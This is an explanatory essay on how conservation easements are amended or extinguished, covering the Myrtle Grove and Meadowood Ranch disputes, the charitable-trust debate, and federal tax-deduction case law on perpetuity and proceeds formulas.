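In February 1997 the Millers sued for breach of contract in the District of Columbia. They asked the court to enforce the letter or award damages, which they estimated at $250,000 or more. The National Trust answered that the letter was only an agreement to agree, that it rested on the mistake about the strip, and that enforcing it would make a charity breach its duty to the public.

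The Maryland attorney general filed a second suit in a Maryland court in July 1998. The suit named both the Millers and the National Trust as defendants, but the court soon moved the National Trust to the plaintiff's side. The attorney general argued that Donoho had made a gift to a charity for the people of Maryland, and that the gift created a charitable trust even though the deed never used that term. Nothing in the state's easement statute suggested that the legislature meant to set aside the ordinary law of charitable gifts. In a supporting brief, the Land Trust Alliance and several other groups added that the phrase about "other easements" concerned only the procedure for making a change.

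On this view, a holder that wants to depart from the terms of the gift has to go to court. A judge can change the administrative terms of a charitable gift under a doctrine called administrative deviation, which modern courts apply fairly generously. Changing the purpose requires cy pres, which is available only if the purpose has become impossible or impracticable. The attorney general said that the Millers had not shown this and that their motive appeared to be money. Donoho had kept the whole farm going on a limited income, and the Millers could have cut their costs by selling the 45-acre lot with its restrictions in place.

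The National Trust also argued that if the court allowed the subdivision, the Trust should receive the full value of the development rights, an estimated $1.54 million, to buy a replacement easement elsewhere. Under the letter, it would have received less than a twentieth of that. McLaughlin cautions that the estimate seems to cover the rights alone, not the Millers' net gain, but the gap between the two amounts is too wide for that to explain much of it.

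The parties settled in December 1998. The National Trust paid the Millers $225,000, and the ban on subdivision stayed. A consent judgment, a court order recording the parties' agreement, bars anyone from amending, releasing or extinguishing the easement without the Maryland attorney general's written consent. The National Trust may still give the routine approvals that the deed leaves to it, such as those for structural work on the manor house. Because the case settled, no court had to decide the contested question of whether the easement was a charitable trust, so the judgment is weak authority for other easements.

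### How holders now decide

Many deeds now include an amendment clause, which lets the holder agree to changes that serve the easement's purpose at least as well as the existing terms do. According to McLaughlin, courts will generally overrule such a holder only for a clear abuse of discretion. The Land Trust Alliance's *Big win for lasting conservation* reports a Tax Court ruling that a donor can include such a clause and still keep the tax deduction. Without such a clause, as in Donoho's deed, the holder has to rely on implied powers. McLaughlin would read these to cover corrections, clearer wording, small boundary adjustments, and the addition of land or restrictions.

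The Land Trust Alliance's *Amending Conservation Easements* (2017) sets out seven principles for deciding on a request. An amendment must:

- serve the public interest and fit the land trust's mission;
- comply with federal, state and local law;
- not endanger the land trust's charitable or tax-exempt status;
- give no improper financial benefit to private parties;
- be consistent with the easement's conservation purposes;
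- be consistent with the documented intent of the person who granted the easement and of anyone who directly funded it;
- have a beneficial or neutral net effect on the conservation values the easement protects.

A request that fails any one of them should be rejected. Land trusts that want accreditation must have a written amendment policy consistent with all seven.

The last principle allows trade-offs. An owner might ask to enlarge a building site slightly and offer stricter protection for a patch of wildlife habitat in exchange. The land trust has to judge, with a biologist's help if necessary, whether the land would be at least as well protected as before. It is less clear whether the trust may count benefits outside the original boundary, such as new restrictions on a neighbouring field. The Alliance permits this, but regards any amendment that removes more than a very small piece of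 land as high risk. A 2015 follow-up study for the Alliance documented 29 exchanges of land, 20 of them with acreage figures. The median area removed was 0.6 acres, and the total protected area never shrank.

The rule on private benefit comes from federal tax law. A charity may not use its assets to enrich a private party unless the gain is incidental to a public benefit and small compared with it. The rule is stricter for board members, staff and other insiders. If an amendment might raise the value of the owner's land, the land trust should get an appraisal and then either refuse or negotiate an offset, such as new restrictions or more land. The Alliance tells members not to accept cash as a full offset, but in August 2024 it added guidance to its *Practice 11H* on cash payments that offset part of the gain.

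### Two requests on one farm

Suppose the farmer with 200 acres had reserved the right to build two houses for the children. Fifteen years later, the children have settled elsewhere, and the farmer offers to give up both sites. The Alliance uses a case like this as its example of a low-risk amendment. The amendment increases the land's protection and lowers its market value, so private benefit is not a concern, and the original donor is requesting the change. The land trust's lawyer drafts the amendment, the board approves it, and the trust records it and updates the baseline report. The farmer needs an appraisal only to claim a further tax deduction.

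Suppose instead that the deed allows no new houses, and that the younger farmer who bought the land for $1.2 million asks to build one. An appraiser finds that permission would raise the land's value to $1.4 million. Agreeing would give the farmer a $200,000 gain, which the Alliance treats as a clear case of impermissible private benefit. The farmer might then offer to restrict a neighbouring field, which would lower that field's value by $200,000. That could resolve the financial objection, but the original farmer gave up $800,000 in land value to keep houses off the farm. The new house would still defeat that intent, so the trust should refuse.

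Some requests fall between these two. McLaughlin thinks the National Trust could have offered the Millers one or two well-screened lots in exchange for stronger maintenance duties, money for monitoring and a ban on building in the 20-acre wood. It could then have asked the attorney general and a court to approve the exchange as an administrative deviation. But Paul Edmondson, the National Trust's general counsel when she wrote, told her that Donoho's heirs and the conservation groups would have seen any further subdivision as a blatant violation of the donor's intent.

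### Who has to approve

State law determines whether anyone besides the owner and the holder must agree. In 2014, the Alliance counted only thirteen state statutes that restricted amendment or termination.

In Maine, the owner and the holder can amend an easement by themselves unless the amendment would "materially detract from the conservation values intended for protection". In that case, the amendment is void without a court's approval. The attorney general's office will advise them informally on whether they have to go to court.

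In Massachusetts, releasing all or part of an easement requires a public hearing and a public official's approval. The statute does not mention amendments, but the state agency in charge applies the same procedure to any that conflict with the easement's purposes.

Maryland is not among the thirteen. Its enabling statute sets no special procedure for amendments, so an owner and a holder can simply sign one and record it. The attorney general can still sue on the theory used at Myrtle Grove, but must first learn of the amendment. The Millers' plan came to light partly because house lots need planning permission. An amendment that allowed heavier logging or a larger barn might have gone unnoticed.

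### The case against routine review

McLaughlin concludes that holders should handle clearly harmless amendments themselves and take the others to the attorney general or a court. She does not think this has to be burdensome. Larry Barth, a senior deputy attorney general in Pennsylvania, told her that if everyone agreed on an amendment, court approval there would take a petition and a hearing of perhaps ten minutes.

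Many land trusts in the same state reject the premise. WeConservePA (2015), which supports Pennsylvania's land trusts, argues that a donated easement is an interest in land and becomes a charitable trust only if the parties sign a trust agreement. State law requires a signed writing that shows an intention to create a trust, and the usual deeds don't express that intention. WeConservePA adds that the stated purposes aren't normally the donor's personal conditions, since the land trust generally writes them and uses much the same wording for everyone. Barth told McLaughlin that his office regards these easements as charitable trusts, so a Pennsylvania holder can get opposite answers from WeConservePA and the attorney general's office. Knowles reports in *Amending or Terminating Conservation Easements* that New Hampshire's attorney general has taken the same position as Barth.

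WeConservePA also objects that judges and attorneys general know little about habitat or farming, and that each review would use up money a land trust could spend on conservation. It estimates that Pennsylvania's land trusts amend at most a couple of dozen easements a year, and it knows of no controversy over any of these amendments. It calls Myrtle Grove the notable exception nationally, but does not think one bad case, or even several, would justify special oversight.

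The lack of controversy is weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders often cannot tell what has changed. Land trusts have to describe each amendment on their federal tax returns, but when the Alliance examined 553 reported amendments from a five-year period, 30% had no description, and 12% of the descriptions were unclear. Still, the two sides agree on some points. McLaughlin would not require a judge to approve a corrected boundary, and WeConservePA accepts that courts should step in when a board seems to be straying from its purposes. They disagree mainly about trade-offs, and about whether an outsider should see those before or after the holder signs.

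WeConservePA's remedy is a covenant in the deed that gives another land trust or a public body oversight of changes. The covenant can also let the overseer ask a court to replace a holder that fails to enforce the easement. It covers purchased easements, which the charitable-trust argument may not reach, and puts the decision before people who know about land. But it works only if someone writes it into the deed. A second land trust may also be reluctant to challenge the first, although other conservation groups objected loudly at Myrtle Grove.

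The lawyer Jessica Jay sees a deeper problem in the number of legal regimes that can apply to one amendment. Federal tax rules allow the holder of a deductible easement to extinguish it only through a court, once conservation has become impossible or impractical. The Uniform Act leaves changes to existing doctrines without saying which one governs. The leading restatement of servitude law has a special test for conservation easements, and the Alliance's principles leave most decisions to the holder. Jay wants clearer guidance from legislatures and courts. Another lawyer, Ann Taylor Schwing, replied in *Perpetuity Is Forever, Almost Always* that it is wrong to promote amendment and termination, and Jay published a response. The Alliance had both of them review its 2017 report, which warns land trusts against both refusing every request and granting every request.

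### Binding people who will know more

A more basic objection is that nobody should make permanent decisions about land. Julia Mahoney, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argued in 2002 that the present generation cannot reliably know which land later generations will want to preserve. The science of ecology will advance, the landscape will change, and people who had no say in the restriction will have to pay to undo it. Korngold's town, which needs a restricted site for a school, is in this position.

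The usual reply is that building also binds later generations, often more tightly, because they can lift a restriction from a meadow but can hardly turn forty houses back into a meadow. McLaughlin adds that under the law of charitable gifts, the donor's control lasts only as long as the gift still does the public enough good. If the sea covers a protected farm, a court can redirect the easement to another purpose. In most states, landowners who doubt their own foresight can agree to a restriction for a fixed term, though they lose the federal deduction.

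These replies work best when a restriction has plainly failed. They are weaker when the land still provides some public benefit but would provide much more as a school. Courts do not treat a charitable purpose as impracticable just because a better one exists, so the town's main remedy then is condemnation, the compulsory taking of the land with compensation.

Myrtle Grove also shows that a holder's later judgement is not always better informed than the donor's. In 1994 the National Trust's staff believed that the buildings and their immediate surroundings mattered most, and that the fields could take some houses. Tom Mayes, the Trust's deputy general counsel, later told McLaughlin that preservationists began at about that time to see historic buildings and the land around them as a whole. Donoho had written that view into her deed in 1975. If the Millers had moved a little faster, the houses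 might have been built before preservationists adopted it.

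## Meadowood Ranch: a holder gives the easement back

The National Trust backed out of the Myrtle Grove deal before any houses went up. In 2002, a county board in Wyoming went further and gave an entire easement back to the landowners. It took more than seven years to restore the easement, largely because the first person to object had no right to sue.

### A gift of 1,043 acres

In the early 1990s, Paul Lowham and his wife owned Meadowood Ranch, about 1,043 acres in Johnson County. Developers were buying scenic Wyoming ranches and dividing them into home sites, and the Lowhams wanted to keep theirs intact, according to the public broadcaster WVIA (2008). The Wyoming Supreme Court described what happened next in *Hicks v. Dowd* (2007). Lowham approached the county commissioners, who set up a Scenic Preserve Trust on 21 December 1993 with themselves as trustees. Eight days later, the family's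 partnership gave the county a perpetual easement over the ranch and full title to one acre of it. Wyoming did not adopt the Uniform Act until 2005, so the acre probably served as the neighbouring parcel that a holder was expected to own under the common law.

The deed prohibited subdivision and the removal of minerals. The state attorney general later quoted its termination clauses in a brief, much of which Weeks and McLaughlin (2010) reprint in *Hicks v. Dowd, Conservation Easements, and the Charitable Trust Doctrine*. The easement could end only if a court found, in a final judgment, that unforeseeable circumstances had made it impossible to continue and that no reform could save its purposes. The county could transfer it only to a qualified conservation body that would go on enforcing it. The donor deducted more than $1 million from taxable income for the gift, according to Western Confluence's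 *An open spaces protection tool worth reforming*.

Fred and Linda Dowd bought the ranch in February 1999, subject to the easement. Two years later, an energy company planned to drill there for coalbed methane, a natural gas held in coal seams. The federal government owned the minerals under the ranch and had leased them to the company, and the law required the Dowds to let the company in. The deed's ban on extraction did not stop the company, because Lowham's partnership had never owned the mineral rights and so could not give them away. But the Dowds feared the county would hold them responsible for the wells. They also said the new roads and equipment would disrupt their ranching, and they wanted to sell a parcel to cover the lost income.

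In June 2002 the Dowds asked the commissioners to end the easement. On 6 August the commissioners signed a quitclaim deed, which transfers whatever interest the signer has. The deed gave the Dowds both the acre and the easement, and declared the easement "extinguished and terminated". The Dowds promised to cover any legal claims against the county. According to LandCAN, an information service for landowners, they paid nothing for development rights that had been worth an estimated $1.2 million in 1993, and then began to market the ranch as two lots.

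The drilling was a good reason to amend the easement, but not to end it. The commissioners could have excused the Dowds for whatever the gas company did and kept the ban on subdivision. Western Confluence reports that the wells affected only a few acres and struck no gas, though the commissioners could not have known that in August 2002.

### Why the newspaper owner lost

Robert Hicks lived in the county and owned its newspaper, the Buffalo Bulletin, whose reporter had attended the August meeting. In July 2003, he and his publishing company sued the Dowds and the commissioners. They argued mainly that the county held the easement in a charitable trust for the public, so only a court could end it.

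In April 2004 the trial judge found that the Scenic Preserve Trust was a charitable trust and that Hicks, as a county resident, was a beneficiary who could sue. He also ordered the parties to notify the attorney general, whose office replied that it did not need to intervene because the lawyers already in the case were representing the public's interests. The judge then reversed himself and dismissed the remaining claims, because Hicks had not filed a timely petition for review of the commissioners' decision.

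On 9 May 2007 the state supreme court upheld the dismissal on a different ground, Hicks's lack of standing. In Wyoming, only the settlor (the person who made the gift), the attorney general or a "qualified beneficiary" can enforce a charitable trust. A qualified beneficiary is someone currently entitled to payments from the trust, or with a secure right to what is left of it. For example, if a donor directs trustees to pay the income from a fund to a particular church, that church can sue them. Hicks benefited from the easement only as a member of the public.

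The court quoted a leading treatise on trusts to explain the rule. A charity's beneficiaries are a large and shifting group, and if any of them could sue, the trustees might spend their time and money on needless litigation. According to the treatise, courts have begun to let more people sue because attorneys general have been lax, but the Wyoming court did not let Hicks sue. Its rule leaves a conservation easement with hardly any qualified beneficiaries, since a view or a wildlife habitat pays no income to anyone. In practice, only the donor and the attorney general could sue. Lowham gave an affidavit about his family's intentions but did not join the suit as a plaintiff.

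Hicks took the attorney general's refusal as permission to carry on, while the Dowds said it should have ended the case. The court accepted neither view. When the attorney general declined, a judge had just ruled that Hicks could sue, so he understandably left the case to private lawyers. Now that Hicks had no standing, the court said, the attorney general had "the opportunity to reassess his position".

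### The attorney general's suit

He filed Salzburg v. Dowd in July 2008. He claimed that the commissioners had broken their duties as trustees, ignored the deed's requirement of a judicial finding, and violated the state constitution by giving away public property for less than its market value. In August 2009 he asked for judgment without a trial.

His best precedent was a 1948 Wyoming case about land given to a charitable association to preserve the memory of Buffalo Bill. The state supreme court had held that the association could not transfer the land without a court's permission. The court did not decide exactly what kind of gift this was, because the rules for charitable trusts applied either way.

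No court ever applied that precedent to Meadowood. According to Western's *New Johnson County Land Wars*, in June 2009 a lawyer who had been advising on the case discovered errors in the commissioners' conveyance of the easement, serious enough that the case might be moot. The parties soon began negotiating and agreed on a stipulated judgment, a court judgment whose terms the parties settle. A University of Denver case list (2023) gives the judgment's filing date as 17 February 2010.

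The judgment restored the easement on the ranch and changed it to make clear that the surface owner was not responsible for the gas company's actions or the effects of drilling. The Dowds had not managed to sell the separate home site, so it rejoined the ranch. The ranch changed hands again in 2011. The commissioners later voted to transfer the easement to the Wyoming Stock Growers Agricultural Land Trust, which Western Confluence describes as better equipped to look after it.

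McLaughlin told the Buffalo Bulletin that the outcome was "a complete victory" for the people of Wyoming. In practice it nearly was, but it left the legal questions open. Because the parties had agreed to the result, no judge had to decide whether a donated easement is a charitable trust when the owner disputes it, or whether a holder may release one by signing a deed. The 2007 opinion doesn't settle these questions either. The supreme court accepted that the Scenic Preserve Trust was a charitable trust because nobody had challenged that finding on appeal. The commissioners had also created it as a trust, with that name and with trustees, whereas most land trusts hold their easements without any such arrangement.

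### What a judge would have asked

If the commissioners had gone to court in 2002, as the deed required, the judge would have applied cy pres or a very similar doctrine. In the standard example, a Massachusetts case from 1867, a donor had left money to promote the abolition of slavery. After the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, the court redirected the fund to help former slaves.

The judge would first have asked whether drilling had made it impossible or impracticable to protect Meadowood. A few acres of wells would hardly have met that test, since the rest of the ranch could still serve as farmland, habitat and scenery. The judge would then have asked whether changing the terms could deal with the wells, and would probably have arrived at something like the 2010 settlement. The judge would have considered ending the easement only if drilling had ruined the whole ranch. If the easement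 had ended, the county would have received a share of the proceeds when the land was sold, to spend on similar conservation elsewhere.

Something similar happened in Chattanooga, Tennessee, where the city held a conservation easement on land next to a new Wal-Mart. According to Weeks and McLaughlin, a development company built a four-lane access road across the protected land. Two non-profits and a private citizen sued both the company and the city. In the settlement, the company gave a replacement parcel and $500,000 for conservation, and paid the plaintiffs' legal fees. The court approved the terms after finding that the easement's purpose had become partly impossible or impractical.

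### Two views of a donated easement

While the Wyoming litigation went on, the state university's law review published four articles debating it. C. Timothy Lindstrom, a staff lawyer at the Jackson Hole Land Trust, wrote the first and third. McLaughlin and W. William Weeks, a former executive of The Nature Conservancy, wrote the replies. Both sides accepted that an easement can sometimes end, and McLaughlin said in High Country News' *Two weeks in the West* that the issue was how easily it can.

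Lindstrom thought a holder and an owner may agree to change or end an easement as they "see fit", within limits set by property law, federal tax law and the holder's own policies. He considered a release improper if it gave a private person a net financial benefit or failed to advance conservation on that land or nearby. Like WeConservePA, he argued that easement deeds don't show a clear intention to create a trust. He also feared that having to go to court over small amendments would discourage landowners from donating.

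*In Defense of Conservation Easements* (McLaughlin and Weeks, 2009) argues that a donated conservation easement is a restricted gift because it protects a specific piece of land for stated purposes. A charity can spend an unrestricted $50 cheque on anything within its mission, but if a donor gives money for research on a particular disease, the charity must use it for that, even if the donor never wrote the word "trust". On this view, the holder of a donated easement needs a court's approval to end it or defeat its purposes.

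Lindstrom agreed that the Meadowood release was void, but only because the state constitution bars a county from giving public assets to private people without adequate payment. Weeks and McLaughlin answer that this rule would not have protected the ranch if the Dowds had paid $1.2 million for the easement, because the county could have spent the money on roads or schools without breaking it. They also think federal tax law is no substitute, because the tax authorities can penalise a land trust but cannot cancel a release or restore an easement, and they have even less power over a county.

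Both sides can cite the text of the Uniform Act. Lindstrom relied on the provision that parties may modify or terminate a conservation easement "in the same manner as other easements". A neighbour who owns a right of way can release it, so on a plain reading a land trust can too. Weeks and McLaughlin point to another provision, which preserves the courts' power to modify or terminate an easement under "the principles of law and equity". But that provision does not by itself require a holder to go to court.

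The drafters' official comments favour McLaughlin and Weeks much more clearly. The drafters originally wrote that the Act left existing charitable trust law intact, and that an attorney general might be able to enforce an easement as supervisor of charitable trusts. In 2007 they added that a holder, as trustee, "may be prohibited" from ending an easement without first going through cy pres. The word "may" leaves the answer to each state's trust law. Courts often use such comments to interpret a uniform law consistently across states, but Wyoming's legislature adopted the Act in 2005, before the cy pres comment was written. McLaughlin also advised the Uniform Law Commission on the 2007 changes, so they are not wholly independent support for her position.

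The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, went further in its *Restatement (Third) of Property: Servitudes* (2000). It recommends special rules, based on cy pres, for ending any conservation easement that a public body or charity holds. If the original purpose fails but the restriction could serve another conservation purpose, the restriction should normally continue for that purpose. The Restatement bases this on the public's interest in the land, so its rules cover not only donated easements but also purchased ones, which McLaughlin and Weeks largely leave aside. However, a restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it.

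Courts have often ruled more narrowly. In Bjork v. Draper (2008), an Illinois appeals court considered an easement on the grounds of a historic house. The land trust had agreed to several amendments that the new owners requested. One allowed landscaping that hid the grounds from public view. Another removed 809 square feet from the easement for a driveway turnaround, in exchange for the same area next door. The land trust argued that a statute allowing it to release an easement must also allow it to make lesser changes. The court disagreed and threw out the amendments because they conflicted with the deed, which required a judicial proceeding to extinguish any part of the easement.

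Nobody in Bjork argued that the easement was a charitable trust, so the ruling supports McLaughlin and Weeks's result without adopting their theory. They think the theory would have helped the land trust, because a judge could then have approved the harmless changes as administrative deviations. They also think the owners could have had their turnaround if the amendment had allowed it on the protected land without removing that land from the easement.

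Eight years later, the Virginia majority in White Cloud relied on Lindstrom's favourite phrase, but only to interpret a deed. No holder in that case was trying to give an easement away.

McLaughlin and Weeks have the better argument about a donated easement like Meadowood's, whose deed named its purposes and required a judge to end it. A donor would seem to have little reason to negotiate such terms if the holder and the next owner could cancel them by agreement. But McLaughlin and Weeks overstate their case when they write that no authoritative source supports the contrary view, because the wording of the Act gives that view some support. The case for a court's involvement is weaker still where a holder bought its easement with unrestricted money and the deed is silent about termination.

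### Who can object

The Meadowood deed already required a court's approval, but the commissioners and the Dowds signed the release without it. Neither had any reason to enforce the clause against the other. A duty to go to court, whether it comes from trust law or from the deed, has no effect on two willing parties unless someone else can sue.

Neighbours are the obvious candidates to enforce an easement, since they are likely to notice construction. In Tallman v. Outhouse (2009), a New Hampshire court refused to let an adjoining landowner enforce a conservation easement. According to the University of Denver's case list, the court asked "why would anyone grant a conservation easement" if present and future neighbours could interpret and enforce it. A farmer might trust a land trust to be reasonable about a new barn, but not trust every future owner of the house across the road. Neighbours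 might also sue to protect their own view of the land or to win an unrelated quarrel.

The case list includes Tallman among the authorities against the charitable-trust theory. But that theory normally gives the right to sue to the attorney general, not to neighbours, so someone could accept both Tallman and the theory. Illinois, by contrast, lets neighbours sue if they own property within 500 feet.

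Wyoming's courts still take a strict view of standing. Bloomberg Tax's *Wyoming Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal of Taxpayers Suit Against Johnson County Board* (December 2025) reported that taxpayers had lost a suit over the same county's finances because they could not show a personal stake different from the general public's. The suit did not involve easements, but Hicks had failed for much the same reason.

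That leaves a heavy burden on the attorney general. Lindstrom worried that a hostile attorney general might use trust law to attack easements. But only a court can apply cy pres, and the attorneys general in Maryland and Wyoming both used the doctrine to defend easements. Inaction is the more likely problem. Wyoming's attorney general learned of the release by May 2004 but did not sue until July 2008, and he might never have sued without the newspaper owner's failed suit.

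A donor can reduce this dependence by naming a third-party enforcer in the deed. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 66, Senate* (2005) expressly recognises a third party's right to enforce an easement. This right largely resolves the objection in Tallman, because the donor chooses who may sue and can pick an organisation experienced with easements. If the Lowhams had been able to give this right to a state-wide conservancy in 1993, the conservancy could have challenged the 2002 release without anyone's permission.

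A determined holder can protect an easement for decades without outside help. Once the holder agrees to release it, the easement survives only if someone else has the right to object, finds out about the release and decides to act. Hicks found out and acted but had no right to sue, and the attorney general could sue but at first chose not to. A steward of model weights could also come to agree with the developer that a restriction should end. The restriction would then lapse unless an outsider, such as the attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, had the power to prevent it.

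## What federal tax law requires of a perpetual restriction

The Meadowood deed provided that only a court could end the easement, and only after unforeseen changes had defeated its purpose. That wording closely follows a federal tax regulation. A landowner who wants an income-tax deduction for an easement must include terms like these in the deed, whether or not state law requires them. The deduction has therefore made many easements harder to undo. It has also attracted investors who cared mainly about the tax saving and claimed deductions far larger than their easements were worth.

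### The conditions for a deduction

Federal tax law normally allows no deduction for a gift of only part of someone's interest in a property. *Code Section 170(h)* makes an exception when the donor gives a qualified interest in land to a qualified organisation, exclusively for conservation purposes. The use of the land must be subject to "a restriction (granted in perpetuity)", and the conservation purpose must be "protected in perpetuity", but the statute doesn't define either phrase.

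Congress made the deduction permanent in 1980. The Sixth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, recounted the history in *Oakbrook Land Holdings, LLC v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2022). Congressional committees feared that taxpayers would use easements to avoid tax, and wanted recipients to have "the commitment and the resources" to enforce them. They also knew that changes on the surrounding land might one day defeat an easement's purpose. A coalition of land trusts persuaded Congress to let the Treasury write the rules for that situation.

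*Reg. 1.170A-14 Qualified Conservation Contributions*, which the Treasury issued in 1986, requires the restriction to be legally enforceable against later owners, for example through recording. Any mortgage lender must agree that the easement ranks ahead of its own rights. A donor who reserves rights that might harm the land, such as a right to extract minerals, must give the holder a record of the land's condition before making the gift and written notice before using those rights. In such cases, the deed must also let the holder inspect the land and sue to have it restored, so much of a land trust's routine work is a condition of the donor's deduction.

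A donor cannot guarantee that land will serve its conservation purpose forever, so the regulation treats the purpose as protected in perpetuity if the easement can end only under two conditions. An unexpected change in the surrounding conditions must make it impossible or impractical to keep using the land for conservation, and a court must extinguish the restriction. When the owner later sells the land, the easement's holder must receive a share of the proceeds and spend all of it on similar conservation. McLaughlin explains in *Internal Revenue Code Section 170(h)* that the money is meant to replace what the public has lost.

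The regulation also allows some risks that are "so remote as to be negligible" on the date of the gift. For instance, a state law that requires owners to re-record restrictions every thirty years does not by itself make an easement temporary. The National Trust's architect had used the same phrase about changes to the Myrtle Grove easement.

If the deed's formula for the holder's share of the proceeds is wrong, the donor loses the whole deduction, not just the amount of the error (Tax Notes, 2022). Correcting the deed later generally doesn't save the deduction, because the gift must meet the requirements when the donor makes it.

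### Four disputed clauses

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began to search deeds for terms that might let an easement end or change. The IRS's *Chief Counsel Advice 202020002* (2020) lists 121 selected rulings on charitable deductions from 2012 to April 2020, most of them about conservation easements. Four cases show how far courts have accepted the IRS's objections.

The deeds in Carpenter v. Commissioner (2012) allowed conservation easements on Colorado land to end if their purpose became impossible, either through a court or by written agreement between the owner and the easement holder. The Tax Court denied the donors' deduction because the owner and holder could end the easement without a judge. In a 2021 memo, IRS lawyers restated the position that a deductible easement can be extinguished only through a court proceeding.

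In Belk v. Commissioner (2014), the owners of a golf course of about 185 acres in North Carolina had claimed a $10.5 million deduction for an easement on it. With the holder's consent, they could replace land under the easement with neighbouring land of equal conservation and market value. The Fourth Circuit held that this did not satisfy the statute, which requires a restriction on "the real property", because that phrase means one identifiable piece of land. The owners argued that the public would never lose any conservation value. But if the boundary could move, nobody could be sure that the appraisal and the baseline report described the land that would stay protected.

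In Pine Mountain Preserve v. Commissioner (2020), the Eleventh Circuit rejected the IRS's challenge to an easement's amendment clause. A developer's deed in Alabama let the owner and the holder amend the easement as long as the change was consistent with its conservation purposes. The IRS argued that they might amend the protection away. The court answered that the parties to an agreement can normally amend it anyway, so the clause did not make the easement any less perpetual. In its view, "perpetuity" means only that the easement will not automatically return to the donor or the donor's successors. This is a sensible answer to an objection that would have disqualified many ordinary deeds, but the court assumed that holders may amend easements like other agreements. Those who regard donated easements as charitable trusts dispute that assumption.

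Kaufman v. Shulman (2012) concerned a Boston couple who had given an easement on the front of their house. Their mortgage lender agreed to respect the easement but kept first claim on any insurance or condemnation money. If the state took a property for $5 million when the owners owed such a lender $4 million, only $1 million would remain for the easement holder, even if the deed entitled it to $2 million. The Tax Court thought the easement therefore failed to meet the regulation, but the First Circuit disagreed. The Kaufmans had given the holder a full right to claim its share from them, and they had no power to make the bank give up its own claim. The court added that unpaid property taxes also commonly rank ahead of other claims, so the IRS's reading would have disqualified almost every easement. The Kaufmans still lost their deduction, because the Tax Court later found that local historic-district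 rules already limited changes to the house and that the easement was worth nothing.

### Dividing $5 million

The longest dispute concerned the formula for the holder's share. The regulation fixes that share as a proportion on the date of the gift:

holder's share = value of the easement / value of the unrestricted land.

If an easement lowers the value of a $1 million property by $400,000, the holder's share is $400,000 / $1,000,000 = 40%. Suppose a court later extinguishes the easement and the property sells for $5 million, of which $1 million comes from buildings the owner has added. Under the regulation, the holder receives 40% of $5 million, or $2 million. Many deeds instead deducted the value of the owner's improvements before applying the percentage, which would give the holder 40% of $4 million, or $1.6 million.

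The $400,000 difference is 40% of the buildings' value. An owner could fairly object to a land trust getting any of that, since the trust gave up nothing when the owner built them. When the Treasury proposed the formula in 1983, the New York Landmarks Conservancy called the result a windfall for the holder, said it would deter donors, and asked the Treasury to drop the rule.

A fixed percentage can also hurt the holder. Suppose the nearby town has grown, and the land without the buildings would now sell for $4 million unrestricted but only $1 million under the easement. The easement then accounts for $3 million, or 75% of the land's value, but a holder with a fixed 40% share would receive only $1.6 million. The Brandywine Conservancy, which also commented on the proposal, wanted holders to receive the greater of the original percentage and the percentage at extinguishment. The final rule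 sets the original percentage as a minimum, so a donor may agree to the more generous formula but does not have to.

The Fifth Circuit was the first appeals court to interpret the formula, and it sided with the IRS. In PBBM-Rose Hill v. Commissioner (2018), it held that a deed may not subtract anything from the proceeds, including the value of improvements, before applying the percentage. The court did not decide whether the regulation was valid, because the taxpayer had not challenged its validity in the Tax Court.

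Other taxpayers then challenged the regulation itself. The Administrative Procedure Act requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. Ninety organisations had sent the Treasury more than 700 pages about the proposed easement rules, and about a dozen of them mentioned the proceeds formula. The Treasury said it had considered every comment, but it answered none of those about the formula.

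David Hewitt, who ran cattle on family land in Alabama, gave an easement on 257 acres in 2012 and valued it at $2.8 million. His deed used the $1.6 million version of the calculation. The IRS disallowed the deductions he and his wife had carried forward, and the Tax Court agreed. In *Hewitt v. Commissioner of IRS* (2021), the Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision. It held that the Landmarks Conservancy's comment was significant and that the Treasury's failure to respond to it made the rule invalid, at least as the IRS applied it to improvements.

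Less than three months later, the Sixth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in Oakbrook. That deed was less generous to the holder than Hewitt's. It fixed the holder's share in dollars on the date of the gift and then subtracted the value of later improvements. In the example above, the holder would have received nothing, because the $1 million subtracted exceeds the $400,000 share. The court found the comments too slight to require an answer. The Landmarks Conservancy had objected that the rule was unfair and would discourage donors, but had not explained how its objections related to Congress's requirement that the protection be perpetual. One of the three judges thought the regulation was invalid but would have refused the deduction under the statute alone. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023.

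The Eleventh Circuit seems right about the comment. The Landmarks Conservancy had identified a specific problem and illustrated it with numbers, and the Treasury could have answered in a paragraph. But the defect was procedural, and the court did not rule that the formula was unreasonable, so the Treasury could adopt it again with a proper explanation.

### The rule after Valley Park Ranch

The U.S. Tax Court had upheld the regulation in 2020, but it reversed itself in *Valley Park Ranch, LLC v. Commissioner* (2024). A company had claimed $14.8 million for an easement on about 46 acres in Oklahoma. Under the deed, a court that extinguished the easement would also set the holder's share of the proceeds. Seven of the thirteen judges found the proceeds rule invalid, and two more agreed with the result without reaching that question. The majority then tested the deed against the statute alone.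 It adopted the Eleventh Circuit's narrow meaning of "perpetuity" and found that the deed satisfied it, although nothing in the deed required the holder to spend the proceeds on conservation.

The ruling left in place the separate provision that calls for a court proceeding, and it did not decide whether the easement was worth $14.8 million. It also does not bind the appeal courts. The Tax Court hears cases from the whole country but follows the precedents of whichever regional court would hear the appeal. The split appears to have lasted into late 2026, so a donor's position still depends on location. The formula remains a condition of the deduction for a taxpayer in Tennessee, which is in the Sixth Circuit, but not for one in Alabama or Georgia, which are in the Eleventh. Where the regional appeal court has not decided whether the rule is valid, the Tax Court will probably follow Valley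 Park Ranch.

A donor can avoid the problem by using the regulation's formula anyway. Congress told the IRS to publish model wording for extinguishment clauses, and the IRS did so in April 2023. It gave many existing donors about three months to adopt the wording, but excluded those in syndicated deals.

Mondaq's *Tax Court Thoughtfully Reconsiders And Reverses Its Position*, a law firm's article that favours taxpayers, criticises the IRS for using the proceeds rule to wipe out deductions for real gifts when extinguishment has rarely been a practical concern. The criticism has some force, because in Hewitt's case a dispute over money that the holder might never be owed put the whole deduction at risk. But the IRS was by then contesting hundreds of very large deductions, and it had a reason to prefer such arguments. A court can decide from the text whether a deed contains the right clause,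 whereas a dispute over value usually takes a trial with rival appraisers.

### Deductions for sale

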